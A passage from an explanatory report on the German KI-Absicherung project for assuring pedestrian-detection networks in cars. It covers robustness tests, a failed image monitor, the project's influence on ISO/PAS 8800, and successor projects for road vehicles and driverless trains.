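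As a shortcut, Valeo's engineers took a finished network, sharply raised the learning rate (which controls how much the network changes at each training step), and then lowered it again. They hoped each cycle would produce a new network about as different from the last as one trained from scratch. In the first experiment, the resulting networks differed less from one another than four networks Valeo had trained from scratch. A developer who relied on them would therefore underestimate the role of chance and might credit a useless mechanism with an improvement. In 2022 Valeo tried other learning rates and cycle lengths, but none reproduced the results of full training.

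### The workstream on brittleness

Valeo provided the safety engineers, or "safety buddies", for the workstream on brittleness. At the first meeting in 2021, they selected the most relevant mechanisms. In the first half of 2022, they held four workshops with the developers to find out what each mechanism could contribute to the safety argument, and then drew two GSN trees.

One tree covers development. It contains arguments that AugMix and FZI's adversarial training make a network more robust. In adversarial training, developers train the network on images deliberately altered to mislead it. For each mechanism, the safety engineers had to argue separately that it improves overall robustness and that its side effects are negligible. For example, a network might become more robust to noise but miss more people in clear images.

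The other tree is for assessing a finished network. Valeo applied its reusable argument pattern for robustness to three types of disturbance, each with a test tool from a different company:

| Disturbance | Test tool |
|---|---|
| Sun and brightness | Merantix testing framework |
| Random noise | Opel's assessment with distorted images |
| Local motion blur | neurocat's corruption framework |

The engineers ran each comparison of original and altered images for a base network and for one hardened with AugMix.

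As an invented example, suppose the base network finds 90% of pedestrians in clean images and 60% in noisy ones, while the hardened network finds 88% and 80%. AugMix would then have reduced the loss caused by noise from 30 percentage points to 8, but lowered detection in clean images by two points. Since most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, the safety engineer would have to decide whether that two-point drop is negligible.

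Nagel reports that Valeo compared the robustness of the two networks, but he gives no scores for the comparison and does not say which network did better. Project specialists also published a picture of one street scene with artificial rain, showing the outputs of a base network and a network hardened with AugMix. This single example illustrates the networks' outputs but does not measure their robustness. Readers can see from this account how the tests fit into the safety argument, but not how strongly the results support it.

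If the image alterations in a test resemble those used in AugMix training, the hardened network may score well because it was trained on similar images. It could still fail in a kind of bad weather that neither the developers nor the testers simulated.

### The hypothesis about cyclists

The project's specialists looked for groups of people whom a detector often misses, using a visual analysis tool that combines the metadata with the detector's results in tables and plots.

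In one case, the analysts plotted each pedestrian's height in pixels against the detector's IoU for that person. Larger pedestrians generally had better scores, but some had surprisingly low ones. The analysts drew a box around these points in the plot, and the tool displayed the corresponding images. Several showed people riding bicycles, so the analysts hypothesised that the detector does not recognise cyclists well enough.

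To test the hypothesis, an analyst would have to compare cyclists with people on foot of similar size and visibility. The analyst would also need to check the labels, because the partners had to decide whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian. If the hypothesis were correct, developers could add cyclists to the training data. The tool helps with the earlier step of finding a pattern nobody had thought to look for among thousands of images.

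### A failed monitor and discarded arguments

In late 2020 Valeo tested whether Bosch's autoencoder could recognise images unlike those in its training data. An early version of the safety argument relied on this monitor as evidence. Valeo trained the autoencoder on Synthia scenes at dawn, then tested it on new dawn scenes and on scenes in rain, in autumn and on winter nights.

The reconstruction errors for familiar and unfamiliar conditions overlapped so much that Valeo could not tell them apart. The engineers tried two other error measures and compared the compressed codes directly, using three distance measures. None of these separated the two groups.

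Valeo also trained a segmentation network on the same dawn scenes. Its output was unusable in the unfamiliar conditions, so a warning would have been essential. But the engineers inspected about 50 further images and found no connection between the autoencoder's errors and segmentation quality. Nagel concludes that Valeo could not confirm the monitor's effectiveness for its intended use. The test covered one autoencoder and one training condition, so it does not rule out monitors of this kind in general.

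The partners left the argument for the Meta LRP mechanism out of the overall case because there was still no experiment to support it by the end of 2021. LRP usually stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces a network's output back through its layers to calculate a heat map. Valeo had drawn up a GSN tree for the mechanism in 2020, discussed it with the developers and presented it to the other partners in 2021.

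The partners also dropped their early demonstration example, a heat-map argument about a fault involving pixels outside the box around an object. Valeo had planned tests to show that a heat-map metric could detect this fault, and had grouped similar cases to keep the number of tests manageable. The example fitted into the overall argument, but the partners left it out because it was too simplified, concerned a monitor rather than the detector, and followed a strategy they had since abandoned.

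### Detectors that recognise body parts

Feifel, a co-author of the Houben survey, has since developed detectors whose reasoning is easier for people to follow. Feifel's dissertation begins with an example of the brittleness that the project studied. After Feifel added "salt and pepper" noise (scattered black and white pixels) to a street image, a state-of-the-art detector missed the pedestrian directly in front of the car.

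Feifel changes a network's design and training so that it has to recognise body parts, whereas a heat map explains the output after the fact. The network turns each part of the image into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for one body part, such as arms, similar to one another and different from those for other parts. The network recognises an arm by comparing its list with a reference list for arms, and simple rules then combine the body parts with the boxes around whole people. Engineers can measure how clearly the network separates the body parts and use the result as evidence in a safety argument.

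This design also helps with the gap between synthetic and real images. Feifel trained a detector on SynPeDS images with labels and on real street images from the Cityscapes data set without labels. The detector adapted successfully to the real images. In an example with salt and pepper noise, it found the critical pedestrian, although the noise caused inaccuracies.

Feifel also questions how researchers usually score detectors. A common benchmark uses the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The 11 published detectors Feifel compares have miss rates between 8.7% and 12.0%. The benchmark counts only people more than 50 pixels tall in the image and no more than 35% hidden, limits Feifel calls arbitrary. Feifel's own evaluation focuses on the pedestrians who matter most for safety,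 such as someone crossing directly in front of the car rather than someone sitting on a distant bench.

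## Influence on ISO standards, and the projects that followed

The partners wanted other companies to adopt their method, so one of the project's work packages dealt only with standards bodies and certification organisations. According to Nagel, its staff had to identify the relevant committees, prepare results for them and act as a neutral first contact for committees that wanted to know more. Where no suitable committee existed, they were to encourage someone to found one. The specialists working on the safety argument and the test strategy supplied the technical content.

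In June 2022 Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to the committee writing ISO/PAS 8800, the planned document on AI in road vehicles, and to ASAM, an association that develops common data formats for the car industry.

### The route into ISO/PAS 8800

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 September 2021, more than nine months before KI-Absicherung ended. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the project's concept of an evidence-based safety argument went into the definition of ISO/PAS 8800. The concept also went into the mobility chapter of a roadmap for AI standards from the German standards institute DIN.

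This is the clearest record of a contribution, but it comes from one of the partners and does not identify the passages the project influenced. It also dates from December 2022, two years before ISO published the final text. In the foreword to that text, ISO credits only the responsible committee.

Several people worked on both the project and the ISO document. Nagel writes that Valeo and other project partners were helping write the document. Fraunhofer IKS (2023) reports that Simon Burton, its scientific director for safety assurance, headed the international expert group at ISO. Burton was also lead author of the paper that Hüger cites for the project's evidence workstreams. Gimm and Schicktanz explain that most contact with outside bodies went through individual partners who already sat on the committees. Ideas could therefore reach ISO without a formal submission, which makes them hard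 to trace.

There is less evidence that the project influenced ASAM. Gimm and Schicktanz only recommend that the project's ontology and labelling specification be used in ASAM's work, including OpenODD, a format for describing operational design domains, and OpenLABEL, a format for labels. In a talk at an ASAM conference, *Data loop for AI development in safety-critical applications according to ISO/PAS 8800*, Bossert (2026) connects both formats with ISO/PAS 8800. This makes the recommendation seem sensible but does not show that ASAM used the project's material.

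### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning.

The document extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and leaves hazard analysis to those two standards. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to prescribe in detail what makes it safe enough. Developers therefore have to write an assurance argument for their own system, and the document gives principles for doing so.

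Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows what this involves for a network that detects traffic signs. The work starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, how many camera frames it needs to recognise a sign, and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably. From this they derive requirements for the network, among them:

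- It must detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers then translate these requirements into something they can measure on images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score that reflects missed signs, false alarms and box accuracy, and sets the minimum at 0.90. The network must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Developers must also justify the translation, because the score measures how well boxes overlap in an image, while the original requirement is in metres.

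Developers must also set requirements for the data. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a vehicle that will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They find too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones. People who had no part in development assemble the final test set, which includes hard combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network's score stays above 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches half strength.

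The example also shows how much a requirement depends on its wording. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a network could miss one stop sign in 20 completely and still detect signs in 95% of frames. The robustness requirement would expose this only if the missed signs shared a listed condition, such as fog. Hawkins does not say how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are permissible, although the other limits depend on that number.

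### How the document compares with the project

| Topic | KI-Absicherung | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Engineers derive them from loss scenarios, using STPA | Each one must trace back to a requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure; an annex gives an STPA example |
| Insufficiencies | Safety concerns are causal factors that can leave a weakness in the network | A causal model links root causes to errors; the document also covers hardware and software faults |
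| Data | An ontology helps engineers check coverage and balance | Every data set needs a defined life cycle, a safety analysis and requirements that trace back to the AI's safety requirements |
| Assurance argument | A GSN tree rests on four kinds of evidence | A project-specific argument rests on several categories of evidence; an annex gives an example structure |
| Operation | Monitors in the car flag unfamiliar conditions | Guidance covers technical safety measures, field data, regular re-evaluation of the argument, and re-approval after retraining |

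The project's work and the ISO document are most alike in the causal model and the assurance argument. This similarity alone does not show that ISO took either from the project, because STPA and assurance cases are older than both. ISO also names other sources for its concepts, including an annex on machine learning in ISO 21448 and another in the draft of ISO/TS 5083. The evidence for influence is Gimm and Schicktanz's report and the involvement of the same people in both.

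The biggest difference is that ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the time after a car goes on sale. Manufacturers have to plan how they will collect data from the road and what they will do if the data reveal a new risk. Hüger argued in 2021 that AI needs continuous assurance, but the project's own argument dealt mainly with the evidence a manufacturer needs before release.

### Neighbouring documents and the revision

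ISO/TR 4804 is a technical report on the safety and cybersecurity of automated driving. Its successor, ISO/TS 5083, has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. In *AI and Functional Safety*, Simkin (2023) summarises the report's scope as the properties, risk factors, methods and processes that matter when such functions use AI. The report sorts applications into classes by what the AI does and by how well existing standards fit the technology. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the general framework but does not use these classes explicitly. A more formal successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have several parts, including *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was registered in May 2024 and collects application examples.

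In February 2026 ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 "to be revised", and the following month it received a proposal for a full International Standard in several parts. It also dropped an earlier plan for a multi-part PAS, which would have included *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. In June ISO began a separate project on how to apply the existing document to automotive use cases.

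On 7 October 2026 ISO registered the first two parts of the new standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early stage, so developers still have to work with the 2024 edition.

### The sister projects and Valeo's plans

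The other three original projects of the KI Familie were KI Data Tooling, KI Delta Learning and KI Wissen. KI Data Tooling worked on producing and managing data for training and testing. KI Delta Learning looked for ways to adapt a trained network to new conditions, such as a different sensor, without retraining it from scratch. KI Wissen combined learning from data with existing knowledge, such as traffic rules and the laws of physics.

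KI Data Tooling used one of KI-Absicherung's synthetic data sets until it had generated its own data. The two projects also compared their ontologies so that they would describe street scenes in compatible terms. Gimm and Schicktanz do not mention KI Delta Learning or KI Wissen in their account of cooperation with other projects, so any transfer to those two is harder to establish.

In 2022, Valeo planned to use what it had learned in its products. Nagel lists five product groups with a target date of 2025 or later, including pedestrian detection during parking and the combination of camera and lidar data in cities. Valeo also intended to use this knowledge in AIthena, an EU project on trustworthy and explainable AI.

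### Safe AI Engineering

The most direct successor is Safe AI Engineering, another KI Familie project, which runs from March 2025 to February 2028. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* states that the project builds on KI-Absicherung's results. The project has 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros, of which 17.2 million is public funding, according to DLR's *Safe AI Engineering*. Ulrich Wurstbauer of the technology firm DXC Luxoft and Frank Köster of DLR coordinate the work.

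Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF, Opel, Intel, Luxoft, DLR, FZI and Fraunhofer took part in both projects. The newcomers include Mercedes-Benz, the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute and TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to Germany's technical inspection organisations. KI-Absicherung had no partners like the last two. They matter because the new project is meant to help authorities approve vehicles.

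The example is again a network that detects pedestrians. The partners plan to develop and test their method in three successive use cases, starting with static scenes and ending with complex, moving traffic. This order lets them check whether the argument works in a simple setting before they add motion. In moving traffic, a detector that misses someone in one frame may find them in the next, so engineers have to judge its performance over a whole sequence of frames.

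The safety argument is to cover the AI function's whole life cycle, from planning and development through testing and deployment to monitoring on the road. KI-Absicherung had already included monitors in its argument. A life-cycle argument also has to cover what happens when a monitor raises repeated alarms, or when developers retrain the network and some of the old test results no longer apply.

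Fraunhofer IKS co-leads the work on the formal basis of the argument. Its researchers are turning safety requirements into design contracts and looking for a way to measure how far a component fulfils its contract. They also want to quantify confidence in the argument. These tasks continue KI-Absicherung's work on safety contracts and on weighing uncertain evidence.

DLR's institute is working on data that developers can reuse after changing the original system. KI-Absicherung had run into problems reusing data from lidar scanners mounted at different heights. DLR is also developing monitors that estimate the AI's uncertainty and use it to assess risk.

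Fraunhofer IKS and DLR describe the project's aims and methods but report no test results, so it is too early to say whether the argument holds in the harder use cases.

### safe.trAIn and driverless trains

From January 2022 to March 2025, the research project safe.trAIn worked on a similar problem for driverless regional trains. It studied how an operator can show that AI is safe enough to watch the track. DIN's *Safe.trAIn* describes a consortium led by Siemens that designed a fully automated train system and validated it in a virtual test field. DIN helped turn results into two published specifications, one on terminology and one on describing a train's operational design domain. The second draws on work from other industries, including carmaking.

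Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list five pillars of the project's safety argument:

1. Development processes suited to perception
2. Redundant components in the system's architecture
3. An understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
4. Tests with real and simulated data
5. Monitoring during operation

Most of these have counterparts in KI-Absicherung, but safe.trAIn also used a numerical safety target. It considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning that the system may fail in one of every 100 situations in which it is needed. Thomas and Conrad show how hard it is to derive such a figure from human performance. The common assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target. But recent studies found that train drivers could prevent only 30% of collisions with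 obstacles even in good visibility, which suggests a much less demanding one.

Gimm and Schicktanz record an exchange between KI-Absicherung and safe.trAIn during KI-Absicherung's term, and Fraunhofer IKS, BIT Technology Solutions and the Merantix group worked on both projects. TÜV Rheinland's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* reports that one of safe.trAIn's partners also assessed an example safety case, so someone other than its developers examined the argument. None of this shows that safe.trAIn took over KI-Absicherung's assurance case. The link between the projects is clearer in the idea of safety concerns.

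### From a list of concerns to pass-or-fail requirements

safe.trAIn used the "landscape of AI safety concerns" to guide its argument. Schnitzer and colleagues define a safety concern in almost the same words as Hüger's talk on KI-Absicherung. They credit the definition and an initial list of concerns to earlier literature and add a procedure for turning each concern into requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met:

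1. A team of AI, safety and railway specialists selects the concerns that apply. A project that uses no synthetic data, for example, can drop the concern about synthetic data.
2. The team breaks each concern down into specific goals.
3. For each goal, it writes verifiable requirements, often with a numerical threshold.
4. Developers measure the result and improve the system until it meets every requirement.

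Schnitzer and colleagues try this on a network that marks the track in camera images. One concern is that good results on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones. They first require the network to perform about equally well on both:

|performance on real images − performance on synthetic images| ≤ threshold

Performance here is the average overlap between the track the network marks and the true track. Hypothetical scores of 0.82 on real images and 0.85 on synthetic ones would pass if the allowed difference were 0.05. But the network might reach similar averages while reacting to different features, so the second requirement compares the patterns of activity inside the network. If real and synthetic images produce patterns that differ too much, the synthetic data are questionable even if the scores are close.

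Some concerns require judgement. For the network's design, for example, a set number of independent experts might have to approve the developers' reasons. For deliberately manipulated images, the team argues that an attack on the train is so unlikely that it needs no robustness test. KI-Absicherung had trained networks to resist such manipulation, so the same concern can lead to different evidence in different applications.

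Compared with KI-Absicherung's catalogue, the landscape makes it easier for an auditor to see which concerns still lack evidence. It also places each concern at a stage of the AI's life cycle. But its thresholds are only symbols in a formula, so specialists have to choose the values. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed limit for one component can create false confidence, because the effect on the whole train may be unclear. They do not claim that their example measurements are enough to prove a concern absent.

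### Driving systems without a separate detector

All these arguments depend on engineers being able to test a perception component by itself. An end-to-end driving system may have no such component, because one large learned model turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands. Safe AI Engineering still uses a pedestrian detector as its example, and Schnitzer and colleagues use a track detector, so neither tests whether the method works for an end-to-end model.

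ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, so it can apply to such a model. The planned second part of its successor is also meant to support extensions to new methods. But engineers cannot determine from a general scope which evidence to collect.

For an end-to-end model, engineers could still start from the car's failure to brake for a pedestrian, as KI-Absicherung did, and check whether the training data cover the ODD. A limit on the share of missed pedestrians would be harder to use, because the model need not report pedestrians. Engineers would instead have to test complete driving situations to judge whether the car brakes in time. Some end-to-end models also output a list of detected objects that engineers can check, but even a perfect list would not prove that the model uses it when deciding whether to brake.
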